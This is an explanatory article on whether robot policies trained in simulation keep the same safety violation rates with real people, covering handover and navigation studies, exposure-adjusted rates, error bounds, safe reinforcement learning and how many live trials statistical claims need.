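# Do robot policies learned in simulation behave the same with real people, and how many live trials does it take to tell?

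## What is being compared when a policy moves from simulator to robot

Developers often train and test robots in a computer simulation before using them in the real world. A typical example is a robot arm that learns to hand objects to people. It carries a screwdriver towards an open hand, turns the handle outwards and stops before the gripper touches the fingers. The arm can learn these movements through reinforcement learning, a common training method in which a program tries many movements, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and gradually adjusts the rule it uses to choose movements. This learned rule is called the policy. It determines the robot's next action from what the robot senses, such as camera images and the angles of its joints.

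Most of this trial and error takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm, the object and the hand would move and what the cameras would show. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting situation to an end. A live trial is a rollout on the physical robot, with or without a person taking part. Questions about safety or conduct also need a rule, for example that the robot must not touch the receiver's hand or drop the object. A violation is a rollout in which the robot breaks a stated rule at least once, so a handover in which it brushes the receiver's fingers three times counts as one violation. The violation rate is the share of rollouts that are violations.

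Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026), in *R2HandoverSim*, tested handovers both in simulation and with real people. Their simulator has an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper, 16 household objects and a model of a human hand. The hand is placed at random within reach and stays still. A rollout passes the safety check if neither the arm nor the gripper touches the hand. The team then ran the same four handover methods on a physical arm with 30 people, for 600 live trials. These methods predict where the robot should grip and present the object. They are not policies learned by reinforcement, but the comparison is still between a rate in the simulator and a rate on the robot.

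### Why simulated rollouts are many and live trials few

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so it would be unreasonable to ask a volunteer to interact with it ten thousand times. Reinforcement learning needs large amounts of interaction, which *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) describes as expensive, safety-critical and often ethically constrained when it involves real people. Simulation removes most of these limits. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026). Developers can also repeat a simulated experiment from the same starting point, which is hard to do with physical objects.

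Testing on the robot is slow because a laboratory usually has only one or two robots of a given type, and after each trial someone has to put the objects back and record what happened. According to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, most studies therefore report success rates from about 20 to 40 live trials. Larger projects also run far more trials in simulation than on the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) covers five vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Its results come from 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 live ones, with only five live trials for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance.

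The numbers can be even smaller when people take part. *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* (2023), in which a person hands objects to a robot, reports live tests with two people in a pilot and six more in a user evaluation.

A robot that breaks a rule in one handover out of ten, on average, has about a 12 per cent chance of never breaking it in 20 independent trials, and about a 13 per cent chance of breaking it in four or more. The rate observed in a few trials is therefore only an estimate of the underlying rate, and its confidence interval (the range of plausible values around it) is wide.

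### Three things "the policy transfers" can mean

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that are often confused. The reality gap is the set of differences between the simulator and the real world, from friction to camera noise. The performance gap is the difference between the same policy's results in simulation and in the real world. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, because a policy may be robust to the simulator's errors. The performance gap is the one that matters to a user of the robot, and a developer who says that a policy "transfers" may be making any of three claims about it.

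Agreement in level means that the violation rates in simulation and on the robot differ by no more than a set margin, which developers should choose before the trials. Agreement in order means that the policy with the lower violation rate in simulation also has the lower rate on the robot. Agreement in kind means that the same kinds of failure occur in both.

The table below compares one simulated result with three possible outcomes of live testing. It uses invented figures for three handover policies and a margin of five percentage points.

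| Policy | In simulation | Live: level only | Live: order only | Live: kind only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, touches the fingers | 13%, drops the object | 30%, drops the object | 45%, touches the fingers |
| B | 12%, touches the fingers | 12%, drops the object | 36%, drops the object | 38%, touches the fingers |
| C | 14%, touches the fingers | 11%, drops the object | 42%, drops the object | 30%, touches the fingers |

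When only the level agrees, every live rate is within three points of the simulated one, but policy A goes from safest to least safe and the failures are of a different kind. When only the order agrees, a developer who chose A from the simulation chose correctly, but will see three violations in ten handovers instead of the expected one. In the last column, the simulation predicted what would go wrong, but not how often or with which policy.

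Simulated and live rates can agree in level but not in order only because the margin is greater than zero. If each live rate may lie up to *m* points from its simulated counterpart, two policies can change places unless their simulated rates differ by more than 2*m*. A margin of five points therefore guarantees the ranking of policies only if their simulated rates are more than ten points apart.

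Much of the research on simulators is about whether they rank policies in the same order as the real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that developers should judge a simulator less by its realism than by whether "method A beats method B" carries over to the robot. That is a sensible test for someone choosing between methods. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a benchmark with 20 live and 80 simulated trials per policy, measures whether live and simulated trials favor the same policy of a pair, and explicitly does not claim to match absolute success rates. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five policies for arranging household objects, both on a low-cost arm and in a simulated copy of it. The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real arm but overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points.

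A ranking from simulation may also hold with real people for the top method but not for those below it. In the handover study by Zhang and colleagues, the method with the highest success rate in simulation also came first with real people, but the method that was second in simulation, less than two points behind, came last with real people.

Knowing how policies rank against each other is rarely enough for safety. A requirement such as "the gripper touches the hand in no more than one handover in a hundred" limits each policy's contact rate, and three policies can be ranked correctly even when all of them exceed that limit by a wide margin.

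Agreement in kind, meaning that a policy succeeds and fails in the same ways in simulation and on the robot, gets less attention, partly because it is harder to quantify. A dropped paper cup and a screwdriver pressed into a palm each count as one violation in a violation rate. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly note that two policies with the same success rate may fail in different ways, some of which can be critical once the robot is in use. Successful attempts can also differ, as in *X2Real* (2026), where one policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100 per cent of real attempts and 80 per cent of simulated ones but went about it differently in the two settings.

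*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* measures something close to agreement in kind. It varies the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects, and tests whether the change that hurts a policy most on the robot also hurts it most in simulation. This is narrower than agreement in kind, because a new layout could hurt a policy in both places but make it miss the object in one and knock the object over in the other.

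*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared policies' safety violations in simulation and on a robot, using household tasks with explicit safety rules. The comparison covered twelve matched cells, each a combination of policy, task and condition tested in both places. One failure appeared in both, with the same policy knocking an object over before opening a drawer. Across the twelve cells, however, simulated and live violation rates had practically no linear relationship (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect).

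### A violation rate needs its exposure

Any violation rate depends on how much the robot did, because a robot that never moves never touches anyone. Readers can therefore compare two rates only if they know how much the robot did in each case.

Suppose developers run two handover policies 100 times each. Policy D begins the task in 90 rollouts and touches the receiver's hand in 18 of them. Policy E freezes in 70 rollouts, begins the task in the other 30 and touches the hand in 12. E has a lower violation rate than D, 12 per cent against 18, only because it begins the task less often. When it does begin, it touches the hand in 40 per cent of rollouts, compared with 20 per cent for D.

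The engaged violation rate is the violation rate among only those rollouts in which the robot began the task. It fits together with the overall rate in a simple identity:

**violation rate = share of rollouts engaged × engaged violation rate**

For D this gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and for E it gives 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The identity holds as long as a rollout without engagement cannot count as a violation. Peng and colleagues use the identity throughout their analysis and define their terms so that this condition is met. A rollout becomes engaged when any part of the arm first touches a task object, and if something else breaks a rule before then, it does not count against the policy.

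That definition suits tasks with crockery on a table better than tasks involving a person. If the arm struck the receiver on its way to the screwdriver, the statistics would omit the collision because engagement would not yet have begun, unless the receiver's hand counted as a task object. For handovers, it is safer to count engagement from the arm's first movement.

Before any training on the benchmark's own demonstrations, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested seemed safe in 78 to 83 per cent of rollouts, but in between half and four-fifths of those rollouts the robot never touched a task object. Training made the robots more active. With π0.5, the share of rollouts in which the robot touched a task object rose from 41 to 84 per cent, while the violation rate in those rollouts fell from 54 to 21 per cent. The overall violation rate fell from 22.3 to 17.5 per cent. With SmolVLA, a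 smaller policy, the violation rate in such rollouts also fell, but activity grew faster, and the overall rate more than doubled, from 16.8 to 37.3 per cent. A reader who saw only the overall figures would conclude that training had made SmolVLA more likely to commit violations when it touched objects.

The same arithmetic can produce a false match between simulator and robot. If a policy engages in 80 per cent of simulated rollouts and violates in 10 per cent of those, its overall violation rate is 8 per cent. If real camera images degrade its performance, so that it engages in only 40 per cent of live trials and violates in 20 per cent of those, the overall rate is still 8 per cent, even though the robot is twice as likely to violate when it engages. A claim that the levels agree should therefore cover both how often the policy engages and how often it violates when it does.

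The order of the checks can also hide a difference in exposure. Zhang and colleagues assign each failed rollout to the first check it fails, and contact with the hand is the last check. On objects that have to be presented in a particular way, two of their methods failed for hand contact in 7.8 and 7.2 per cent of all simulated rollouts, but only 56.6 per cent of the first method's rollouts reached that check, compared with 73.2 per cent of the second's. Dividing the contact failures by the rollouts that reached the check gives contact rates of about 14 and 10 per cent.

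The length of a rollout also matters, because a longer task leaves more time to break a rule. When Peng and colleagues ran their drawer task on the physical robot, they ended it once the drawer was open and its path was clear. They warn against comparing rates from this shortened task with those from the full task.

### What a person adds to a live trial

A live trial with a cup and a drawer tests how the robot handles real physics. When a person takes part, that person also makes choices, so the violation rate depends on both the robot and the person.

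Real people react to a robot, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent them as simplified agents with predefined motions and basic responses. Jiang and colleagues distinguish open-loop models, in which the simulated person moves without regard to the robot, from interactive models, in which the person adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler model than either, a hand that does not move. Their real participants turned their wrists and changed their approach to suit the way the robot presented the object, and three of the four methods had success rates 3.7 to 8.1 points higher with real people than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants' help, which seems right, although the study's design cannot separate that help from other differences between the two settings. The higher success rates do not show whether the handovers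 were safe, because the live results cover only success rates and times, with no separate count of hand contacts, and a receiver who reaches in to help also brings the fingers closer to the gripper.

Human behaviour can also lower a robot's success rate. *MobileH2R* (2025) ran live tests of a mobile robot that takes objects from people, counting a collision with the person's body as a failure. The robot succeeded in 24 of 30 trials when users simply handed the object over, and in 19 of 30 when they might sit, walk downstairs or work against the robot. With so few trials, the size of that drop is uncertain.

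People also learn over the course of a study. Zhang and colleagues had each participant receive the same five objects from all four methods, 20 handovers in total, so participants had already received every object three times when they reached the last method. Randomising the order of the methods kept practice from systematically favouring one of them, but participants still became more practised as the session went on. A violation rate averaged over such a session therefore doesn't describe a person's first handover or their hundredth.

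People also differ in reach, caution and how they hold out a hand, so twenty handovers with one participant are weaker evidence about people in general than one handover with each of twenty participants. Experimenters can reduce some of this variety by specifying how participants present objects. In the pilot for *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, two participants made 60 handovers each in set poses, while the six later users handed objects over however was most comfortable. Set poses are easier to reproduce in a simulator but less like how people will treat the robot.

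The stated rule may also miss how a person judges what happened. In the simulator of Zhang and colleagues, one method had the fewest hand contacts, 3.6 per cent on average, but the 30 participants gave it the lowest ratings for perceived safety, a mean of 2.4 out of 5. Its grasps tended to cover the part of the object that the receiver wanted to take, so people had to reach awkwardly around the gripper.

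## Why a violation rate can change outside the simulator

A simulator can be slightly wrong at a single time step. During a handover, for example, it might give the screwdriver a 2.0 per cent chance of slipping in the gripper when the real chance is 2.1 per cent. A rollout has many such steps, and probability theory gives a limit on how far their errors can move the violation rate.

### How small errors add up

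One way to measure the error at one step is the total variation distance, written ε. It is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event at the next step. It is 0 when the simulator and the world behave identically, and 1 when nothing that happens in one can happen in the other. If slipping is the only difference in the example, ε is 0.001.

Now imagine a simulated and a live rollout that start in the same state and share their luck. At each step, one random number between 0 and 1 decides what happens in both. Below 0.020 the screwdriver slips in both, above 0.021 it slips in neither, and only a number in between makes the two rollouts differ. Mathematicians call this a coupling. With the best possible coupling, the next states are identical with probability 1 − ε. The policy then has the same information in both rollouts and chooses its action in the same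 way, so the argument repeats at the next step. If the error never exceeds ε, the rollouts are still identical after *T* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*T*. Identical rollouts either both contain a violation or both do not, which gives the bound:

**difference between the two violation rates ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*T***

For ε = 0.001 and *T* = 200, the rollouts stay identical with probability of about 0.82, so the violation rates can differ by up to 18 percentage points. Two hundred steps take 20 seconds for a policy that chooses ten actions a second. With the same ε, the largest possible gap is about 5 points after 50 steps and 39 points after 500. To guarantee that the gap stays within 5 points over 200 steps, developers would need a simulator with ε below about 0.00026.

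A gap of 18 percentage points can occur. Suppose the simulated receiver never moves, while the real one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching into the gripper at each step. A policy with no violations in simulation would then have a live violation rate of 18 per cent.

Usually the gap is much smaller than the bound. Total variation distance counts two outcomes as entirely different even if a cup lands only a tenth of a millimetre further left in one of them. Many simulators compute a single exact next state, which the real robot almost never reproduces, so ε is close to 1 and the bound permits any gap. Most small differences don't matter, because the policy adjusts to the cup's new position. Some rollouts will also have violations only in simulation and others only on the robot, and these partly cancel out when the two rates are compared.

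The bound also requires the starting situations, the policy and the definition of a violation to be the same in both settings. The error must stay below ε in every state the rollouts can reach, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next, such as the camera image and any commands that have not yet reached the motors.

A more forgiving bound comes from As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*. They measure how far apart the simulated and real next states are (the Wasserstein distance) rather than whether they coincide. Their bound concerns cost, a number that the policy incurs for unsafe steps, with later steps counting for less. The expected cost on the robot is at most the average cost in simulation plus a penalty:

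**penalty = γ*L* / (1 − γ) × average distance between simulated and real next states**

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much later steps count, and *L* is the steepest rate at which expected future cost can change with the state. If γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 99*L*. The bound is useful when similar states have similar expected future costs. Near a person's hand, similar states often have very different ones, because a few millimetres separate a touch from a miss, so *L* may be very large where violations are most likely.

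Measuring ε is hard even without a person. Developers would have to return the robot and the objects to the same state thousands of times, give the same command and compare the outcomes with the simulator's. A thousand repetitions would still have a 37 per cent chance of missing an event with a probability of one in a thousand. People cannot be reset, since they remember the previous attempt and may trust the robot more or less because of it. A fast policy may put people in situations that a cautious one never creates, so an estimate of ε from trials with one policy may not apply to another.

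### Contact physics, and robots that slid along walls

Contact is an obvious source of error for a robot that grips things. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators save computing time by treating bodies as rigid and using simplified contact points, friction or springs. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, this can produce unstable grasps, forces with no physical cause and unrealistic motion. Even a good model needs the right values for friction and mass, which are hard to measure and can change over time. Small numerical errors also accumulate over long tasks.

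Reinforcement learning can make these errors more serious because it rewards any behaviour that works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only there. Kadian and colleagues found a clear case in Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots learn to navigate buildings. When a virtual robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall, as many video games do to make human control smoother. Policies learned to cut corners by sliding, but a physical robot's bump sensors stop it when it touches a wall. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line, even if the line passed through a wall, so some paths were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible route.

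The team scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room containing cardboard obstacles and tested nine policies in the room and in its virtual copy. They used three layouts, five routes and three repetitions, which made 45 live runs per policy and 405 in total. The live runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated tests took less than a minute.

With the simulator settings of a 2019 public competition, eight of nine policies had success rates close to 100 per cent in simulation, but their live success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and live success rates across all nine was only 0.18. Turning off sliding in the simulated tests raised it to 0.844. For path efficiency, a score from 0 to 1 that combines success with route length, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. Of the 36 policy pairs, the number that simulation ranked in the wrong order by this score fell from nine to five.

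These correlations are probably somewhat inflated. The team tried eleven levels of simulated motor noise, each with sliding on and off, and chose the combination that gave the best correlation for these same nine policies, but did not test it on new ones. The flaw itself is not in doubt, because the paths that run through walls are clearly visible.

The fix did not bring every policy's simulated score close to its live score. One policy, which used only colour images and was trained with sliding, scored 0.80 for path efficiency under the competition settings and 0.64 with sliding off, close to its live score of 0.61. Another, which estimated depth from its camera images, fell from 0.80 to 0.44, well below its live score of 0.58. Policies trained with sliding were also not always worse on the robot. The colour-image policy did better live than two similar policies trained without sliding but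 with motor noise, which scored 0.33 and 0.44.

Habitat still has sliding on by default, according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025). Researchers now commonly turn it off, but published code shows that one method, FGPrompt, used the default in both training and testing.

### Sensing and delay

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, but a physical robot has to estimate positions from its sensors. When Kadian and colleagues estimated their robot's position from its wheels and motion sensors, the estimates were off by about 40 centimetres on average. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal, so they could not have judged success reliably from those estimates. They mounted a laser scanner on the robot, which reduced the error to about 7 centimetres.

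The virtual room also had to be accurate. Removing 5 per cent of the triangles that made up its surfaces reduced the correlation with live results by 23 per cent. Adding noise does not always make a simulator more realistic. The correlation was highest with no simulated motor noise, and the team suspected that their noise model did not match the real robot.

Delay matters most when something is moving. If a gripper moves at half a metre per second and the policy's information is a tenth of a second old, the gripper is 5 centimetres past the position the policy is using, which is easily enough to turn a near miss into a touch. Motors can also respond more weakly than in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load and with age, leaving less force for sudden movements.

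*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for robots that move among pedestrians, built from videos that people filmed while walking through cities. Software recovered the walkable ground and the pedestrians' movements from each video, and a virtual robot then learned to cross the scene. In simulation it averaged 1.28 metres per second. The team later ran the policy on a four-legged robot in 20 live trials. One failed because an indoor speed limit of 0.5 metres per second left the robot too little time to get out of an approaching person's way.

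### Simulated people

The pedestrians in this simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. The team compared them with two kinds of pedestrian that react. One kind used a social-force model, in which people move as if the robot and other people were pushing them away. The other used Trajectron++, a program that predicts movement from recorded examples. The team trained a policy with each of the three kinds and tested every policy with all three, on the same 2,155 episodes from videos not used in training.

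The policy trained with social-force pedestrians hit a pedestrian in 7.6 per cent of episodes when tested with the same kind of pedestrian. The rate was 21.1 per cent with recorded pedestrians and 21.8 per cent with Trajectron++ pedestrians. The robot's policy, the streets and the collision rule were the same in all three tests. A plausible explanation is that the policy had learned actions that avoid collisions only if people step aside. Aljalbout and colleagues list this problem, a policy exploiting wrong assumptions about how people behave, as a typical symptom of poor human models.

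The policy trained on recorded paths did better throughout. It collided with pedestrians in 4.4 per cent of episodes with recorded pedestrians, 4.1 per cent with Trajectron++ and 1.8 per cent with social force. As expected, the rate was lowest with social force, where the simulated pedestrians make way. A developer who reported only the 1.8 per cent figure would leave out how much it depends on that behaviour as well as on the policy's safety.

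The rates rose in Arena, a separate simulator with its own street scenes and social-force pedestrians. A version of the policy trained for longer on recorded paths hit a pedestrian in 13.8 per cent of 160 scenarios there. The version trained with social-force pedestrians did so in 39.4 per cent, even though Arena's pedestrians were of the same general type. Part of the rise may come from longer exposure to pedestrians, since the robot took about 46 seconds to reach its goal in Arena and about 12 seconds in the original simulator.

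Recorded pedestrians seem useful for training because the policy has to do all the avoiding. They are a weaker basis for predicting a live violation rate because real people react to robots.

### The violation detector

A violation rate also depends on how developers detect violations. In simulation, a program usually compares the positions and shapes of bodies. On a physical robot, the evidence may come from a force sensor, a distance estimate or an observer.

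Wang and colleagues tested their simulator's collision detector by moving the virtual robot along the path that the person filming each video had walked on a real street. That person presumably bumped into people or walls only rarely, yet the replayed walk passed the simulator's collision criteria in only 72 per cent of episodes. The detector recorded a collision with a pedestrian in 21 per cent and with a fixed obstacle in 7 per cent.

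Some of these may not be false alarms, because the virtual robot occupies a rectangle of 0.7 by 0.5 metres and a person can pass through gaps too narrow for it. Errors in reconstructing a street from a single camera probably account for some of the rest, but the study does not separate the two causes. The trained policy hit pedestrians in only 3.7 per cent of episodes under the same criteria. This does not show that it moves more safely than a person, because its training penalised the same events that this detector counts.

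The detector can also miss collisions. The simulator treats ground the camera has not yet filmed as free of obstacles, so the robot can drive through a wall that never appeared in the video. On average, 15.2 per cent of the policy's path lay mostly on ground the video never showed, compared with 11.2 per cent for the person filming.

The live trials used yet another rule, under which a trial failed if the robot hit a fixed obstacle, came within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian or did not reach its goal. The goal was 8 to 10 metres away instead of at least 15, the encounters followed a script, and the robot ran extra software to monitor for collisions. The policy succeeded in 92.6 per cent of simulated episodes and in 19 of 20 live trials, or 95 per cent. These rates measure different things, even though they are close.

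Developers can avoid some of this by using the same detector in both settings. For example, they can record positions on the robot and run the simulator's collision check on them. The live figures would still contain sensor errors.

### What safe reinforcement learning promises

In safe reinforcement learning, a policy earns a reward for doing its task and receives a separate penalty for unsafe steps. Training looks for the highest reward that keeps the expected total penalty within a set limit. If training succeeds, the policy stays within that limit in the training simulator, but this procedure alone doesn't guarantee that it will do so on the robot.

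A cost budget also differs from a violation rate. It limits the average cost over rollouts, so some rollouts may exceed it, and the cost may count something milder than an accident. In one task from As and colleagues, a four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint is close to the end of its range, which can happen without the robot ever falling over.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no violation of any hard constraint in 5,000 episodes, apparently all simulated. Training without the softer constraints raised the share of time in which the robot exceeded its knee-torque limit from 0.006 to 13.92 per cent. The constraints clearly changed the policy's behaviour, but the experiment used deliberately simple terrain, and errors in the simulator itself would not show up in these figures.

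Training a policy right up to its limit leaves no room for simulator error. In an example from As and colleagues, a policy chooses between two actions. The more rewarding action is also riskier, and in simulation it uses up the budget exactly, so the policy takes it. Both actions are slightly riskier in the real world, so the policy exceeds its budget. This happens however small the simulator's error is, so a policy can break its limit even when simulated and live rates agree within almost any sensible margin.

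### Adding pessimism about the simulator

Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare a policy for the real world, trains it in many versions of the simulator that differ in friction, mass or motor strength. This makes policies more robust, but the constraint usually applies to the average over all versions. The real robot may have a higher violation rate than that average, or may differ from the simulator in a way that none of the versions includes.

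As and colleagues' method, SPiDR, makes the policy pay for uncertainty. At each step of training, the simulator calculates the next state as usual. Several other versions of the simulator then calculate the next state from the same state and action. If their answers are nearly the same, little changes. If they disagree, the method adds their variance, multiplied by a weight λ, to the cost of that step:

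**training cost = ordinary cost + λ × disagreement between the simulators**

The budget stays the same, so the policy has to either avoid situations where the simulators' predictions differ or use less of the budget elsewhere. In simulated tests, eight versions were enough to keep the policy within budget.

SPiDR requires extra caution where the physics is uncertain, whereas a smaller budget requires the same extra caution everywhere. A small remote-controlled race car trained with stricter budgets, including a budget of zero, still exceeded its original limit on the real track.

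The team proves that a policy trained this way keeps to its budget in the real world if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error. That condition may not hold, because disagreement between simulators reveals only the differences that developers thought to include. If every version of Habitat had let robots slide along walls, they could all have predicted the same wrong position. The team's analysis includes a separate term for the remaining mismatch with reality, which does not shrink when more simulators are added.

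The live tests ran five trials per policy on the race car and ten on the four-legged robot, using policies from five separate training runs. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots. With SPiDR, the four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling. With RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning, it followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. The cost results are averages, with no count of how many trials contained a violation, so they cannot be converted into a live violation rate.

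As and colleagues describe the transfer as "zero-shot", meaning that the policy needs no training on the real robot, but choosing λ did involve the robot. They recommend starting with a large, cautious value and reducing it in live tests until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the initial value is large enough, the first live test is safe, but some of the final policy's performance comes from the extra tests.

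*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a larger live test. Its method is another form of pessimism, limiting how bad the worst outcomes can be instead of the average over all outcomes. In 500 live trials with a wheeled robot, the safety rate was 99.2 per cent, against 99.1 per cent in simulation. If the safety rate is a share of trials, about four live trials were unsafe. The success rate fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation to 90.0 per cent in the live trials, which the study attributes to harder physical conditions such as sensor noise and actuation delays. The robot therefore failed more often in the live trials, but hardly ever by becoming unsafe. This is good evidence that the live and simulated safety rates agree, although only for one policy in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout.

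Another approach enforces the distance limit while the robot is running. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) restrict the policy's choice of movements as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or a person, so that the policy cannot choose one that would break the limit. The restriction stays active on the physical robot, so safety depends less on how well the simulator predicted the situation and more on whether the robot measures distances correctly and moves as commanded. The team tracked people and objects with a motion-capture system and acknowledges that the method needs near-perfect perception.

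Liu and colleagues' robot had no collisions in 25 live trials of reaching into a shelf and none in 25 trials of delivering a cup beside a person. Twenty-five trials are too few to rule out a collision rate of several per cent. The trials with a person were also unusually close to the simulation. The simulated person replayed recorded movements and did not react to the robot, and the researchers told the real person to ignore the robot and look at a phone while reaching across the table. They point out that people would normally try to avoid the robot, at least to some extent.

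## How many live trials a claim about violations needs

Liu and colleagues' robot delivered a cup beside a person 25 times without a collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 11 per cent. A short calculation gives this limit, and similar ones give the number of trials that other claims need. They all assume at first that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of a violation in the next, and that the underlying rate stays constant.

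### A record without violations

If a policy's true violation rate is *p*, one trial passes without a violation with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 26 per cent, for example, ten clean trials in a row happen only about 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a good record no more than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the limit:

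**upper bound after *n* trials without a violation = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

This is a one-sided 95 per cent bound, which means that across many studies the true rate would be below the bound in at least 95 per cent of them. Ten clean trials give a bound of 26 per cent, 30 give 9.5 per cent, 59 give 5 per cent and 299 give 1 per cent. From about 30 trials upwards, 3/*n* approximates the bound well. A bound of 0.1 per cent requires nearly 3,000 clean trials.

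Even a rate of 5 per cent is high for a robot that repeats its task all day. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), which describes a simulator for factory work, gives the equivalent arithmetic for completed jobs. A policy that succeeds in 95 per cent of single jobs completes 20 in a row only 36 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in 99 per cent completes 20 in a row 82 per cent of the time. These figures also assume that the jobs are independent, which may not hold in a factory because each job starts from the state the previous one left.

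*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports collisions for three policies that flip a pancake with two robot arms and serve it on a plate. Policy A had no collisions in 18 live trials, and policy C had none in 23. The upper 95 per cent confidence bounds on their collision rates are 15 and 12 per cent, so both policies had too few trials to establish that collisions are rare.

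A safe policy can also fail a strict test by bad luck. If the true rate is 1 per cent, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one violation in 59 trials, which would prevent the developer from claiming a rate below 5 per cent. A longer test can allow for this, because the upper bound is still 5 per cent with at most one violation in 93 trials or at most two in 124. A policy with a true rate of 1 per cent passes the 124-trial test 87 per cent of the time. Developers have to choose the test before they start, because adding trials after a violation gives an unsafe policy extra chances to pass. Special methods allow early stopping without this problem.

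The engaged violation rate includes only trials in which the robot begins the task. Policy E in the earlier example began the task in 30 per cent of rollouts, so it would need about 200 live trials to produce 59 engaged ones.

Simulated rollouts give the same kind of bound with far less effort. Ten thousand rollouts without a violation put the simulated violation rate below 0.03 per cent. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) derive bounds of this type and state that they apply to the robot only if the simulator represents the real dynamics exactly. They also show how to widen the bounds for a simulator with a known maximum error. In the earlier example, where small errors over 200 steps could add up to a gap of 18 percentage points, the bound on the live rate would stay at about 18 per cent however many rollouts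 the developers added.

### When some trials contain a violation

For a count above zero, developers usually want a lower limit as well as an upper one. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, finds both by the reasoning used above. If a robot has *x* violations in *n* trials, the upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer violations would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would occur that rarely. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95 per cent of studies.

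Two violations in 20 trials give an observed rate of 10 per cent and an interval from 1.2 to 31.7 per cent. With 10 in 100 the interval runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent, and with 100 in 1,000 from 8.2 to 12.0 per cent. The third pancake policy, B, had two collisions in 17 trials, so its collision rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 36 per cent.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar bound to a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. With harmless extra objects on the table, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 live trials. The 95 per cent lower bound on its success rate was 64.1 per cent, so its failure rate could be as high as 36 per cent, although the observed rate was 24 per cent. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, and the lower bound was 3.5 per cent.

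Vincent and colleagues' bound is tighter than the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Because counts are whole numbers, the Clopper–Pearson method usually gives slightly more than 95 per cent confidence, and they remove this excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. Their method is statistically valid, but the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is better for safety claims. With the randomized method, two laboratories with identical results can report different bounds. After a record with no failures, the method also gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate whenever the random number exceeds 0.95, and few people would accept that 20 trials without a violation had shown violations to be impossible.

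### A few trials can refute a match

Suppose a policy has a violation rate of 2 per cent in simulation and then commits three violations in 20 live trials. If the live rate were also 2 per cent, the chance of three or more violations would be about 0.7 per cent, so these 20 trials are enough to reject the claim that the rates are equal. Two violations would not have been enough, because the chance of two or more is 6 per cent.

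The simulated rate is also an estimate, but its uncertainty hardly weakens the conclusion. If it came from 20 violations in 1,000 rollouts, its exact interval would run from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. Even at 3.1 per cent, three or more violations in 20 live trials would happen only 2.3 per cent of the time.

The margin developers allow between the simulated and live rates matters more. If they had decided beforehand that a difference of up to five percentage points counts as a match, a live rate of 7 per cent would still match. At that rate, 20 trials would produce three or more violations 16 per cent of the time and four or more 4.7 per cent of the time, so the developers would need a fourth violation to reject the match.

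Twenty trials reliably detect only large differences between the live and simulated violation rates. If the live rate is 20 per cent, the chance of seeing three or more violations in 20 trials is 79 per cent. That chance falls to 32 per cent if the live rate is 10 per cent, which is still five times the simulated rate. A short test that finds no mismatch is therefore only weak evidence that the rates match.

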